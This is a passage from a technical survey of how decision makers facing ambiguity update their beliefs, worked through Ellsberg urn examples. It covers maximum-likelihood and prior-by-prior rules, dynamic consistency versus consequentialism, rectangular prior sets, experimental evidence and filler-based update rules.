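| Ambiguous urn, priors from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Ambiguous urn, priors from 1/4 to 3/4 | 5/12 | 11/21 |

The agent first preferred the urn with the coin and now prefers the ambiguous one, although it saw the same thing in both. The last row describes another agent with a narrower set of priors. It starts out more willing to bet on the ambiguous urn than the agent with all the priors, and ends up less willing. Heyen attributes both reversals to the same cause. If one set of priors contains another, it may no longer do so after maximum-likelihood updating, because the larger set can include extreme priors with a higher likelihood than all the others, whereas prior-by-prior updating always preserves the containment.

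The reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose it will be able to bet, after the first draw from the ambiguous urn, that the second ball will match the first. The probability of a match is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 whatever the third ball is, so it is the same under all the agent's priors. Once the agent has seen the first ball, black or white, it values the bet at 7/12 and will pay 0.58 for it. Before the draw, the expected loss from that purchase was about 0.024 under every prior.

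A defender can answer that the evidence was less symmetric than it looks. The agent knows that the coin was fair, and a black ball cannot change its mind about that. In the other urn, a black ball is also evidence about how someone chose the third ball, so the agent's view should move further. This makes the direction of the change reasonable, but its size is harder to defend when a black draw is only twice as likely from one composition as from the other. The defender can also lower $\tau$. Below 3/4, neither the reversal nor the bad purchase occurs in this example. But a lower threshold makes the problem rarer without removing it. Heyen concedes the point about the reversal but proves that for every positive $\tau$, some urn with more balls and some longer run of draws produces a similar one.

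### Keeping some of the priors

Cheng proposes a different compromise, called relative maximum likelihood, which shrinks the whole prior set towards its most likely members. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the agent applies Bayes' rule to

$$C_\alpha(E) = \left\{ \alpha p + (1 - \alpha) q : p \in C^*(E),\ q \in C \right\}.$$

Prior-by-prior updating is the case $\alpha = 0$ and maximum-likelihood updating the case $\alpha = 1$. In the urn example, the agent keeps every *a* from 1/4 + $\alpha$/6 to 5/12. A likelihood threshold also keeps an interval that ends at 5/12, so each $\alpha$ has a matching $\tau$:

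| Fewest red balls still allowed | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | Value of black | Value of red | Bet in both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 7/9 or less | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |
| 32 | 1/10 | 4/5 | 4/9 | 4/9 | Either |
| 40 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 | Red |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |

Raising the lower limit from 30 red balls to just over 32 changes the agent's bet. But no setting preserves both plans, because the retained priors do not depend on what yellow pays. With larger state spaces, the two compromises can differ. A threshold removes the priors below a given likelihood and keeps the others unchanged, while Cheng's contraction also depends on the shape of the set.

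Such small changes can matter in applications. Economists have designed ambiguous messages that a sender can use to influence a receiver, usually assuming that the receiver updates prior by prior. Cheng shows that one such scheme, which beats the best unambiguous messages under this assumption, does strictly worse than them whenever $\alpha$ is above 0. The value of $\alpha$ can also depend on the news. Cheng reads an experiment by Liang as evidence for values below 1/2 after good news and above 1/2 after bad news, which would mean that people discard more priors when the news is bad.

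Thresholds help most when the agent starts in complete ignorance. In the earlier drug example, the cure rate is either 1/4 or 3/4; suppose the prior probability of the higher rate can be anything from 0 to 1. Prior-by-prior updating never narrows this range. Strict maximum likelihood makes the agent certain of the higher rate after a single recovery. With $\tau = 1/2$, one recovery leaves the probability of the higher rate between 1/2 and 1, and 75 recoveries among 100 patients leave it indistinguishable from 1. The agent has to judge its original priors by the likelihood of the whole record, as in Epstein and Schneider's model. If a strict maximum-likelihood agent permanently discards priors after each patient, and the first patient recovers, it stays certain of the higher rate whatever happens to later patients.

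A threshold set relative to the best prior still has a blind spot: the best prior always passes, however badly it did. An agent with only one prior can therefore never doubt it. Hill deals with this by giving the agent a nested family $\Xi$ of prior sets, where the larger sets represent beliefs that it holds with more confidence. Each set $C$ has its own absolute threshold $\rho_E(C)$, which is lower for larger sets, and the updated family is

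$$\Xi_E = \left\{ \{p \in C : p(E) \ge \rho_E(C)\}_E \; : \; C \in \Xi \right\}.$$

The outer subscript $E$ means conditioning every member on $E$. The agent drops any level at which no prior remains. To evaluate an act, the agent first determines how much confidence the choice requires and then takes the minimum over the corresponding set.

Suppose the urn agent's best guess is exactly 40 red balls, and that it is more confident of the range from 30 to 50. Give the guess a threshold of 0.7 and the range a threshold of 0.6. The agent discards the guess, because it gave "not yellow" a probability of 2/3, which is below 0.7. From the range, the agent discards the priors with fewer than 32 red balls, which gave "not yellow" a probability below 0.6. The remaining priors, once updated, give black a probability between 4/9 and 5/9. The agent has moved from a precise belief to an imprecise one,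 which none of the preceding rules allows. Hill has in mind an investor whose finely tuned model gave a financial crisis almost no chance, and who should reconsider which model is right after one occurs. The drawback is the number of free parameters, since a modeller has to supply a threshold for each event and each level of confidence unless there are data on the agent's choices, which Hill shows can reveal the thresholds.

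### Ending with a single probability

Other recent rules borrow the idea of maximum likelihood but always leave the agent with one probability distribution. Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, designed the conditional maximum likelihood rule (CML) to prevent dilation. It applies when the agent has a single prior over the states $s$ that matter for its payoff, and only the meaning of the signal $\theta$ is ambiguous. The agent gives each state the benefit of its own most favourable prior:

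$$\mu_\theta(s) = \frac{\max_{p} p(s, \theta)}{\sum_{s'} \max_{p} p(s', \theta)}.$$

In the coin-toss example of dilation, where red had a probability between 3/8 and 5/8, the states are "win" and "lose" and the signal is the coin. After heads, the highest joint probability is 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16 for both winning and losing, so the agent still values the bet at 1/2 and refuses the offer of 0.4 that the prior-by-prior agent accepted. Tang cites an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which ambiguity-averse people typically did not value a similar bet less after an ambiguous signal.

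The rule achieves this by combining priors that cannot all be true. In one of Tang's examples with three states, every prior gives the first state a probability of 4/9 after the signal, yet the rule gives it 1/3. Prior-by-prior updating would have kept the 4/9. The rule also does not extend to the main urn, where the colours are ambiguous. Tang's central axiom requires that a payoff in a given state and signal matter at least as much once the signal has arrived, and no maxmin update rule satisfies it when there are several priors over the states.

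Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, separates ambiguity from aversion to it. The agent has a benchmark prior $\pi$, its best guess, and chooses by expected utility under that prior alone. Around the benchmark is a set of plausible priors that it cannot rule out. On learning $E$, it finds the plausible priors that made $E$ most likely, chooses from their Bayesian updates the one closest to the update of the benchmark (in relative entropy), and uses that from then on. Under some conditions on the plausible set, the result has a closed form:

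$$\pi_E(s) = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(E \cap P_s)} \cdot \frac{\overline{\pi}(E \cap P_s)}{\sum_{P} \overline{\pi}(E \cap P)}.$$

Here $P_s$ is the smallest event containing $s$ whose probability is unambiguous, the sum runs over all such smallest events that overlap $E$, and $\overline{\pi}$ is the highest probability in the plausible set.

In the urn example, the benchmark is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the plausible priors are the usual prior set. The smallest unambiguous events are "black" and "red or yellow". After "not yellow", the highest probabilities are 1/3 for black and 5/12 for red, so the agent again ends with 4/9 and 5/9. In both trees, it was indifferent between betting on black and on red before the news, and strictly prefers red afterwards. All the plausible priors give "not black" a probability of 2/3, so after that news the agent keeps its benchmark and gives red and yellow 1/2 each,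 as Bayes' rule would.

So an agent can depart from Bayes' rule without being averse to ambiguity. Suleymanov cites experiments that fit this, including one by Bleichrodt and colleagues in which about one in five ambiguity-neutral people violated dynamic consistency.

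## Why plans and updated choices come apart

Prior-by-prior updating, maximum-likelihood updating and the rules between them all make the urn agent abandon one of its plans. A better way of selecting priors would not solve this, because the agent's original choices cannot be combined with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

Take dynamic consistency in its usual form, which is stronger than Hanany and Klibanoff's: the agent ranks any two plans that pay the same outside $E$ the same way before and after learning $E$. Write $\succsim$ for "at least as good as" before the news and $\succsim_E$ for the same relation afterwards. For any acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $k$,

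$$
\begin{aligned}
f_E h \succsim g_E h \;&\Leftrightarrow\; f_E h \succsim_E g_E h && \text{(dynamic consistency)}\\
&\Leftrightarrow\; f_E k \succsim_E g_E k && \text{(consequentialism)}\\
&\Leftrightarrow\; f_E k \succsim g_E k && \text{(dynamic consistency).}
\end{aligned}
$$

So replacing the shared payoffs $h$ with other shared payoffs $k$ never changes the agent's original ranking. Savage's sure-thing principle is this condition applied to every event. In the urn example, $E$ is "not yellow", $f$ is the bet on black, $g$ is the bet on red, and yellow pays 0 under $h$ and 1 under $k$. The agent prefers black under $h$ and red under $k$, so it cannot satisfy both requirements.

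The argument doesn't use prior sets, so it applies equally to agents with penalties or capacities. It also shows that the two requirements together restrict the agent's preferences before any news arrives. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024) therefore states them as a single condition on those initial preferences, without mentioning updated ones.

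Hanany and Klibanoff's weaker form applies only to the plan the agent chose. After "not yellow", black must be at least as good as red in one tree, and red at least as good as black in the other. An agent that then gives black and red a probability of 1/2 each is indifferent between them, so it meets both conditions. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. Before the news, this option is worth about 0.31 when yellow pays 0 and about 0.65 when yellow pays 1, so black and red are still the best plans in their respective trees.

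After the news, a consequentialist agent would have to find each bet at least as good as a sure 19/36. An agent averse to ambiguity likes a coin toss between two bets at least as much as the worse of them, so it would have to value the toss at 19/36 or more. But the toss has an expected payoff of 1/2 whichever colour comes up, which is less than 19/36. The weaker form therefore leads to the same conflict once the agent has enough options.

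### What the formal results add

One response is to give up the sure-thing principle and keep the rest of Savage's theory. Epstein and Le Breton (1993) showed in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* that this achieves little. Dynamic consistency implies "probabilistic sophistication" even without that principle, as Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*. A probabilistically sophisticated agent has one probability distribution and ranks acts only by the probability they give to each payoff. It need not maximise expected utility. For instance, it might put extra weight on payoffs that are certain.

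Such an agent still cannot make the urn choices, because no single distribution makes both preferred bets more likely to win. Relaxing expected utility is therefore not enough to allow ambiguity aversion. Hanany and Klibanoff attribute such negative results to strong definitions of dynamic consistency, which allow only a narrow subset of maxmin preferences to be updated.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayes' rule together from axioms on choices before and after information. The usual approach is to assume expected utility first and then consider how to update. The framework is fully subjective, meaning it assumes no known probabilities, and Ghirardato presents the axioms as weak and intuitive.

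All of this assumes that the agent can rank every pair of acts. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* describes a kind of "folk theorem" that dynamic consistency and prior-by-prior updating are equivalent for agents that prefer one act to another only when the first is better under every prior.

### Paying not to hear the news

Free information cannot harm a dynamically consistent agent. The agent can ignore the information and carry out the plan it would have chosen without it, so the information can only add to the plans available to it. Savochkin and colleagues list this among the practical reasons for wanting dynamic consistency, because a consistent agent would not pay to stay uninformed. An inconsistent agent may be unable to ignore the information, because it no longer wants to follow its old plan after learning it.

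The urn agent that updates prior by prior is in this position when yellow pays 1. Hearing "not yellow" makes it switch from red to black, which lowers the value of its bet, as it judges it before the draw, from 2/3 to 7/12. The news is therefore worth −1/12 to this agent. It would be worth 0 to a consistent agent, because the choice of bet affects the payoff only if the ball is not yellow.

If the agent can toss a coin, the loss is smaller but occurs in both trees, because the agent tosses after the news in each. Before the draw, the plan to toss is worth 7/24 when yellow pays 0 and 5/8 when yellow pays 1. Each value is 1/24 below that of the best plan for that tree, so the agent would pay up to 1/24 in either tree to avoid the news.

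The agent may also pay to switch bets. Suppose yellow pays 1, there is no coin, and the agent has registered its planned bet on red. After "not yellow" it values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7, so it will pay up to 1/63 to switch to black. Evaluated before the draw, switching at the full fee is worth only 4/7, while keeping the planned bet is worth 2/3.

These are losses only by the earlier valuation. Switching from red to black leaves the agent better off if the ball is black, and no sequence of trades here leaves the agent worse off in every state. The dispute over which requirement is rational is partly about whether the earlier valuation should override the later one.

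### Naive, foresighted and plan-keeping agents

Preferences alone do not determine what a dynamically inconsistent agent will do. A modeller must also assume how the agent settles the conflict between its earlier and later preferences, and Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, use this as an argument for dynamic consistency. Economists usually consider three such assumptions.

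A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best, assuming it will follow through, and then acts on its updated preferences. A foresighted agent, which economists call sophisticated, works out what it will want at each later point, rules out the plans it would not carry out, and chooses the best of the rest. A plan-keeping agent, often called resolute, does what it planned.

The difference appears when someone offers, before the draw, to lock in the bet for a charge of 0.05. Suppose again that yellow pays 1, there is no coin, and the naive and foresighted agents update prior by prior.

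| Agent | Pays 0.05 to fix its bet | Bet after "not yellow" | Value before the draw of what it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No, because it expects to bet on red anyway | Black | 7/12, about 0.583 |
| Foresighted | Yes, because it expects to switch | Red, already fixed | 2/3 − 0.05, about 0.617 |
| Plan-keeping | No, because it will bet on red anyway | Red | 2/3, about 0.667 |

Without the offer, the foresighted agent ends up with the same bet as the naive one. Foresight lets an agent buy protection against its later preferences, but those preferences still conflict with its original plan, so it cannot follow the best plan unless it can commit itself.

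An agent with foresight uses backward induction, which solves a decision tree starting from its last choice. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that this rules out the original urn choices, because the two trees are identical after "not yellow". When they surveyed the literature in 2007, they found that the existing dynamic models either implied backward induction or left the agent naively inconsistent, and that neither kind could produce the Ellsberg choices in the two trees.

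A plan-keeping agent does deliver them, by betting on black in one tree and on red in the other, and so violates consequentialism. Such an agent might have updated preferences that favour black but bet on red anyway, as a person keeps a resolution. Or its updated preferences might depend on what yellow would have paid, so that it wants to do what it planned. Hanany and Klibanoff take the second view, in the spirit of the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that an agent can be consistent by letting earlier choices influence later ones.

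### Making the prior set rectangular

A maxmin agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if they apply only to one sequence of information, known in advance. Epstein and Schneider work out this case, assuming that the agent knows what kind of news it will receive at each stage. In the urn example, the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow and then learns its colour.

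The condition on the prior set is called rectangularity. With a single piece of news, whether $E$ happened, a set $P$ is rectangular if for any members $m$, $p$ and $p'$ it also contains

$$m(E)\,p(\cdot \mid E) + m(E^c)\,p'(\cdot \mid E^c).$$

The agent can take the probability of $E$ from one prior, the probabilities conditional on $E$ from another, and the probabilities conditional on $E$ not occurring from a third, and the result is still one of its priors. With several stages, the same condition applies at each stage.

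This makes the worst case easy to find, because the minimum can be taken separately for each part. If the probability of $E$ ranges from $\underline{s}$ to $\overline{s}$, the value of a plan is

$$V(f_E g) = \min_{\underline{s} \le s \le \overline{s}} \left\{ s\,V_E(f) + (1-s)\,V_{E^c}(g) \right\},$$

where $V_E$ and $V_{E^c}$ are the values after prior-by-prior updating. With $g$ fixed and $\underline{s}$ positive, the right-hand side rises whenever $V_E(f)$ rises. The agent therefore ranks plans that agree outside $E$ exactly as it will rank them after learning $E$. Epstein and Schneider prove the converse too: if the agent has maxmin preferences at every point, it is dynamically consistent only if its prior set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. They credit Sarin and Wakker with an earlier observation that rectangular sets are sufficient.

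The urn agent's set is not rectangular, because the number of red balls determines two things at once. More red balls make "not yellow" more likely and also make black less likely given "not yellow". To make the set rectangular, let the two vary independently, with the probability of "not yellow" anywhere from 7/12 to 3/4 and the probability of black given "not yellow" anywhere from 4/9 to 4/7. The enlarged set has four corners:

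| P(not yellow) | P(black given not yellow) | Black | Red | Yellow | In the original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/12 | 4/7 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | Yes, 30 red balls |
| 3/4 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | Yes, 50 red balls |
| 7/12 | 4/9 | 7/27 | 35/108 | 5/12 | No |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 9/28 | 1/4 | No |

A bet on black is now worth 7/27, about 0.259, and a bet on red is still worth 1/4. Black-or-yellow is still worth 7/12, about 0.583, but red-or-yellow has fallen from 2/3 to 4/7, about 0.571. The agent plans to bet on black in both trees, and still does so after updating prior by prior. Its plans and updated choices are consistent again, but it no longer shows the Ellsberg pattern, because it no longer prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

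The change comes from the new corners, which give black a probability of 7/27 or 3/7, as if the urn held about 31 or 51 black balls, although the agent knows that it holds 40. Red-or-yellow was attractive because its chance of winning was known, but in the enlarged set that chance is ambiguous.

Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a smaller Ellsberg urn and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They also argue that an agent's prior set can include probability laws the agent doesn't consider possible, because the set represents both what it considers possible and its reasoning by backward induction. On this view, an agent can use the prior with 31 black balls without doubting that there are 40. This makes sense of the enlarged set but doesn't restore the preference for red-or-yellow, which the agent may have had good reason to hold.

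The same enlargement also removes the drop in value caused by dilation. In the earlier coin-toss example, the value of the agent's bet falls from 1/2 to 3/8 whichever way the coin lands. If the agent sees the coin first, the smallest rectangular set containing its priors includes one that gives red a probability of 3/8 after heads and 5/8 after tails. Under this prior the bet wins with probability 3/8, so the agent already values it at 3/8 before the toss and would sell it for 0.4. The drawback is that this prior makes the ball's colour depend on the coin, although the agent knows that the two are independent.

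Rectangularity is more natural when the agent thinks about uncertainty one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider's basic example is an ambiguous random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at each step. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of an upward move is between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step, and allows it to vary from step to step and depend on earlier moves. Its prior set is then rectangular. Epstein and Schneider consider dynamic consistency unproblematic for such processes, which are common in macroeconomics and finance.

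The result changes if the agent believes that every move has the same unknown chance *p* of going up. A bet that the first two moves go in the same direction then wins with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 1/2. In the rectangular set, the chance of repeating the first move can be 0.4 whichever way it went, so the bet is worth only 0.4. A modeller who chooses a rectangular set for convenience may therefore discard the agent's knowledge that the moves are related.

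The enlargement also works only for the news it was designed for. If the agent will instead learn whether the ball is black, the original set is already rectangular, because every prior gives black a probability of 1/3, but the enlarged set is not. Savochkin and colleagues note that an agent that wants both requirements to hold whatever it might learn has to satisfy the sure-thing principle.

Other models of ambiguity also have special cases that meet both requirements. For agents that attach penalties to priors, recursive variational preferences are the counterpart of rectangular sets. Savochkin and colleagues study the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent has a probability distribution over priors, computes an act's expected utility under each prior, and averages these after applying a function that makes low values count more. They find that, unless ambiguity affects only one of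 two stages, both requirements can hold only if adding the same amount of utility to every payoff never changes how the agent ranks acts. The agent's beliefs must also meet a further condition.

### Which requirement people break

Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, tested the conflict directly with a dynamic version of the three-colour urn. More subjects chose in line with consequentialism than with dynamic consistency, and the difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Bleichrodt and colleagues report 73% for consequentialism and 32.2% for dynamic consistency. Only 14.5% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent.

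The subjects in that experiment only imagined that the experimenters had revealed something about the ball, and said what they would then choose. The experimenters also relied on unpaid statements about strength of preference to separate ambiguity aversion from indifference. Bleichrodt and colleagues changed both features in an experiment with 157 subjects at Erasmus University Rotterdam in March 2018.

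They first measured the subjects' attitudes to ambiguity with a bag of 100 cards, 33 of them red and the other 67 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A second bag held 200 numbered cards, 100 odd and 100 even. Each set had 33 red cards, *M* blue and 67 − *M* yellow, with the same *M* for both, and the subjects did not know *M*. The subjects chose a colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and a colour, possibly the same, to bet on if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. A winning bet paid €10.

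Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on *M* + (67 − *M*) = 67 cards whatever *M* is. This plan removes all ambiguity and beats betting on red both times, which wins on 66 cards. But once the subject learns that the card is odd, blue wins on an unknown number of the 100 odd cards, and red wins on 33. An ambiguity-averse person who ignores what an even card would have paid will tend to abandon the plan and bet on red.

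| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |
| Averse | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| All, including ambiguity-seeking and mixed | 157 | 34% | 27% |

The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who began with a plan combining blue and yellow. Seventeen of them switched to red after learning the parity, and four kept to their plan. The group is small, but it is the one for which the two requirements imply different choices.

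The total for dynamic consistency is less informative, because 43 subjects planned to bet on red both times although another plan offered one more winning card. Anyone who chose red throughout counts as dynamically consistent without having resisted a temptation to switch. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard these choices as a mental shortcut. If they are not counted as dynamically consistent, the consistent share falls from 66.2% to 38.9% overall, and to 17.6% among the ambiguity-averse. Both figures are close to those from the 2012 experiment, although the designs differ.

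To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the choice after the news with a choice from the first bag, which a different person had filled. This test assumes that subjects treated the two bags as alike. A subject who suspected that the mixtures differed could fail it without caring about payoffs that were no longer possible. Each subject also learned only one parity, so nobody could observe what the same person would have chosen after learning the other parity.

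This experiment could not distinguish naive subjects from foresighted ones either, since no subject knew in advance that they would make a second choice. Georgalos (2021), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, studied planning as well as the two requirements. The data rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. Among those who were not neutral to ambiguity, most were foresighted, a few were naive and very few kept to a plan against their later preferences. As in the other two experiments, few people gave up consequentialism, but the results suggest that many of those who break dynamic consistency anticipate that their preferences will change.

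In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues classified people similarly. Their subjects divided a sum of money twice, with an ambiguous chance event after each decision. One group played for real money and the other did not. The published version reports slightly more short-sighted behaviour in the group without real stakes, so how many people count as naive may depend partly on how much reason they have to think ahead.

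Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested a different prediction. Their subjects bet on a draw from an urn with known chances and then received a message about the draw. A second urn, with an unknown mix, determined whether the message was true or false. Such a message causes dilation for an agent that updates prior by prior, as the coin did in the earlier example, and lowers the value of the bet. If the bet has an even chance of winning, maximum-likelihood updating gives the same result, because each message has probability 1/2 under every prior and so the agent discards no priors.

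The ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuations, and the ambiguity-seeking ones raised theirs substantially. The averse subjects' result counts against both rules as descriptions of how people respond to such messages. It is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour in Rotterdam, where news that removed a hedge led most of the relevant subjects to avoid ambiguity. The difference may be because people ignore a message whose reliability they cannot judge, but find it harder to ignore an unknown mix of colours on which their own bet depends. Shishkin and Ortoleva did find sizeable reactions to ambiguous messages when the bet itself was on an ambiguous urn.

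Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that models meant to describe behaviour should give up dynamic consistency. The evidence on how people choose after receiving real news supports this, though it comes from a modest number of people. But none of these experiments can show that giving up dynamic consistency is rational. In the same data, 27% of subjects chose a plan with 66 winning cards over one with 67, which doesn't show that fewer chances of the same prize are as good as more. The stakes were also low, since choosing the worse plan cost only about 5 cents in expected winnings.

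Subjects' confidence in their answers does not favour either requirement. In a summary of their data, Dominiak and colleagues report that subjects who violated dynamic consistency were less confident, and so were subjects who violated consequentialism. An experiment that explained the conflict to its subjects and then let them revise their choices would give better evidence of which requirement people accept on reflection, but it would not show whether they were right to accept it.

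## Rules that hold the unrealised payoffs fixed

The urn agent's original preferences do not settle whether black or red is the better bet given "not yellow". They give one answer when yellow pays 0 and another when yellow pays 1. An agent can therefore update by assuming some payoff for yellow and continuing to rank bets as it ranked them before the news with that payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler built a family of update rules on this idea. Choose an act $g$, and after learning $E$ rank any two acts $f$ and $h$ by

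$$f \succsim_E h \;\Leftrightarrow\; f_E g \succsim h_E g.$$

These rules replace every act's payoffs outside $E$ with those of $g$. Under expected utility the replacement payoffs cancel when acts are compared, so every $g$ leads to Bayes' rule, but under ambiguity different choices of $g$ can lead to different rules. Each rule uses the same $g$ in every decision problem, whatever the acts would actually have yielded in the ruled-out states, so these rules satisfy consequentialism.

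In the urn example, the filler is a single number $y$, the payoff assumed for yellow. An act that pays $b$ on black and $r$ on red then has the value

$$V = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{3}b + \frac{1}{4}r + \frac{5}{12}y & \text{if } r \ge y,\\[2pt] \frac{1}{3}b + \frac{5}{12}r + \frac{1}{4}y & \text{if } r \le y. \end{cases}$$

The worst case has few red balls when red pays more than yellow, and many when it pays less.

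With $y = 0$, no act pays less on red than on yellow, so the upper line always applies. The agent ranks acts by expected utility with probability 4/7 for black and 3/7 for red, and bets on black in both trees. With $y = 1$, the lower line always applies. The probabilities are then 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, as under the Dempster–Shafer rule, and the agent bets on red in both trees. With either filler, the agent keeps the plan for the tree whose yellow payoff equals $y$ and abandons the plan for the other tree. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* shows that the Dempster–Shafer rule is in general not optimal when judged before the news arrives.

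### Why the filler has to be extreme

Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which fillers always turn a Choquet agent, whose beliefs are a capacity, into another Choquet agent. According to Wang's summary in *Conditional preferences and updating* (2003), the unrealised event must yield either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. Horie states the condition more exactly in *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities* (2007), where the filler $g$ may give the best outcome in some states and the worst in all the others.

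A filler of 1/2 on the urn shows what goes wrong in between. The table gives the value of each completed bet.

| Payoffs on black and red | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Full bet | 11/24 | 11/24 |
| Full bet averaged with a sure 0 | 7/24 | 8/24 |
| Full bet averaged with a sure 1 | 16/24 | 15/24 |

A Choquet or maxmin agent that is indifferent between two acts stays indifferent after mixing both with the same constant. This agent instead prefers red after mixing with 0 and black after mixing with 1. The weight is one half both times, and a variational agent's preference cannot reverse when only the constant changes. The updated preferences therefore belong to none of the three classes.

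This is because the Choquet integral weights payoffs by rank. Yellow's rank is fixed when the filler is 0, which is always lowest, or 1, which is always highest. A filler of 1/2 ranks above some red payoffs and below others, so the weight on red changes from 5/12 to 1/4 as red's payoff rises past 1/2. But a Choquet agent that cares only about black and red can change its weights only where black and red pay the same.

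Suppose that $g$ pays 1 on a set $T$ of states outside $E$ and 0 on the others. The updated capacity is then

$$\nu_E(A) = \frac{\nu((A \cap E) \cup T) - \nu(T)}{\nu(E \cup T) - \nu(T)}.$$

If $T$ is all of $E^c$, this is the Dempster–Shafer rule. If $T$ is empty, the formula reduces to $\nu(A \cap E)/\nu(E)$, which Eichberger and colleagues call the optimistic rule. The names reflect how the news that $E$ occurred compares with the filler. Pires describes the agent as disappointed under the best filler, because it assumes it has missed the best possible outcome. Under the worst filler, the agent is relieved.

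The theorem covers Choquet agents, but an extreme filler does not guarantee closure for every maxmin agent. Cheng's prior set from the discussion of the Dempster–Shafer rule is a counterexample. It consists of the averages of an even black–yellow split, an even red–yellow split and the uniform prior. With a filler of 1, the bet on red is worth 1/2, under the black–yellow prior. Halving its stake leaves its value at 1/2. A sure payment of 1/4 on "not yellow" is also worth 1/2, under the uniform prior. After the news, the agent is therefore indifferent between the full bet, the half bet and a sure 1/4, whereas a maxmin agent would value the half bet at half as much as the full one.

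### One filler for all acts, or one for each

Fillers can also describe prior-by-prior updating, but the filler then depends on the act. As in Pires's axiom, it is the act's own value given $E$.

Horie puts all these rules into one formula. Split the states outside $E$ into three parts: $T$, where the filler is the best outcome; $S$, where it is the act's own conditional value; and the rest, where it is the worst outcome. For a convex capacity,

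$$\nu_E(A) = \frac{N}{N + M},$$

$$N = \nu((A \cap E) \cup T) - \nu(T), \qquad M = \nu(E \cup T \cup S) - \nu((A \cap E) \cup T \cup S).$$

For a bet on $A$, $N$ is the weight on winning and $M$ is the weight on losing while $E$ holds. The states in $S$ rank between winning and losing, because a bet's value lies between its prizes. If $S$ is empty, $N + M$ is the same for every $A$, and the formula reduces to the fixed-filler rule. Conversely, Horie proves that some such three-way split describes the update if a Choquet agent's updated preferences over acts with two payoffs on $E$ match its original ones under some filler. This filler may vary with the act's conditional value.

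| Filler on yellow | Rule | Value of black | Value of red | Bet in both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Optimistic | 4/7 | 3/7 | Black |
| 1 | Dempster–Shafer | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |
| The bet's own conditional value | Prior by prior | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |

In the rows with a fixed filler, the same prior is worst for every completed act, so the two values sum to 1 and no ambiguity remains. When each bet has its own filler, the worst prior has many red balls for the bet on black and few for the bet on red.

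For acts with three or more payoffs, the formula with $S = E^c$ can differ from prior-by-prior updating. Horie (2007), in *Reexamination on Updating Choquet Beliefs*, gives an example with six states, where an event containing $k$ states has capacity $k^2/36$ and $E$ contains three. Take an act that pays 1, 1/30 and 0 in those three states. The completed act is worth the same as its filler when the filler is 13/210, or about 0.062. Prior-by-prior updating of the core also gives 13/210, but the updated capacity values the act at only about 0.055. The two methods give every event the same lowest probability, but the updated capacity's core contains probabilities that no prior produces when updated. Horie corrected an earlier characterisation by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey by applying the own-value condition only to acts with two payoffs.

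### Taking the filler from the plan

A rule that uses the same filler in every problem cannot preserve both urn plans, because the plans pay different amounts if the ball is yellow. The Machina–Schmeidler rule instead uses the plan the agent chose as the filler $g$. Mark Machina proposed a rule of this kind in 1989 for lotteries with known probabilities, as part of an argument against consequentialism. He and David Schmeidler adapted it to subjective beliefs in 1992.

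On the urn, the agent uses a filler of 0 in the tree where yellow pays 0, and bets on black. In the tree where yellow pays 1, it uses a filler of 1 and bets on red. It thus carries out both plans, and it still rejects the coin toss in both trees. An agent that follows this rule carries out its plan for any preferences and any event. By definition, it ranks acts that agree with the plan outside $E$ the same way after the news as before, so it has no reason to abandon the best of them.

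Hanany and Klibanoff object that the rule breaks closure. When yellow actually pays 1/2, the rule produces the rankings in the earlier table for a filler of 1/2, and these fit neither the maxmin nor the variational model. The rule happens to preserve closure in the two original trees because 0 and 1 are the ends of the scale.

For smooth ambiguity preferences, Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them black. The agent thinks it equally likely that 20 or 40 of the others are red, and applies $\phi(x) = -e^{-\gamma x}$, with $\gamma > 0$, to the expected utility in each case. If yellow pays 0, the rule ranks payoffs $b$ on black and $r$ on red by

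$$-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{3}b + \frac{2}{9}r\right)} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{3}b + \frac{4}{9}r\right)}.$$

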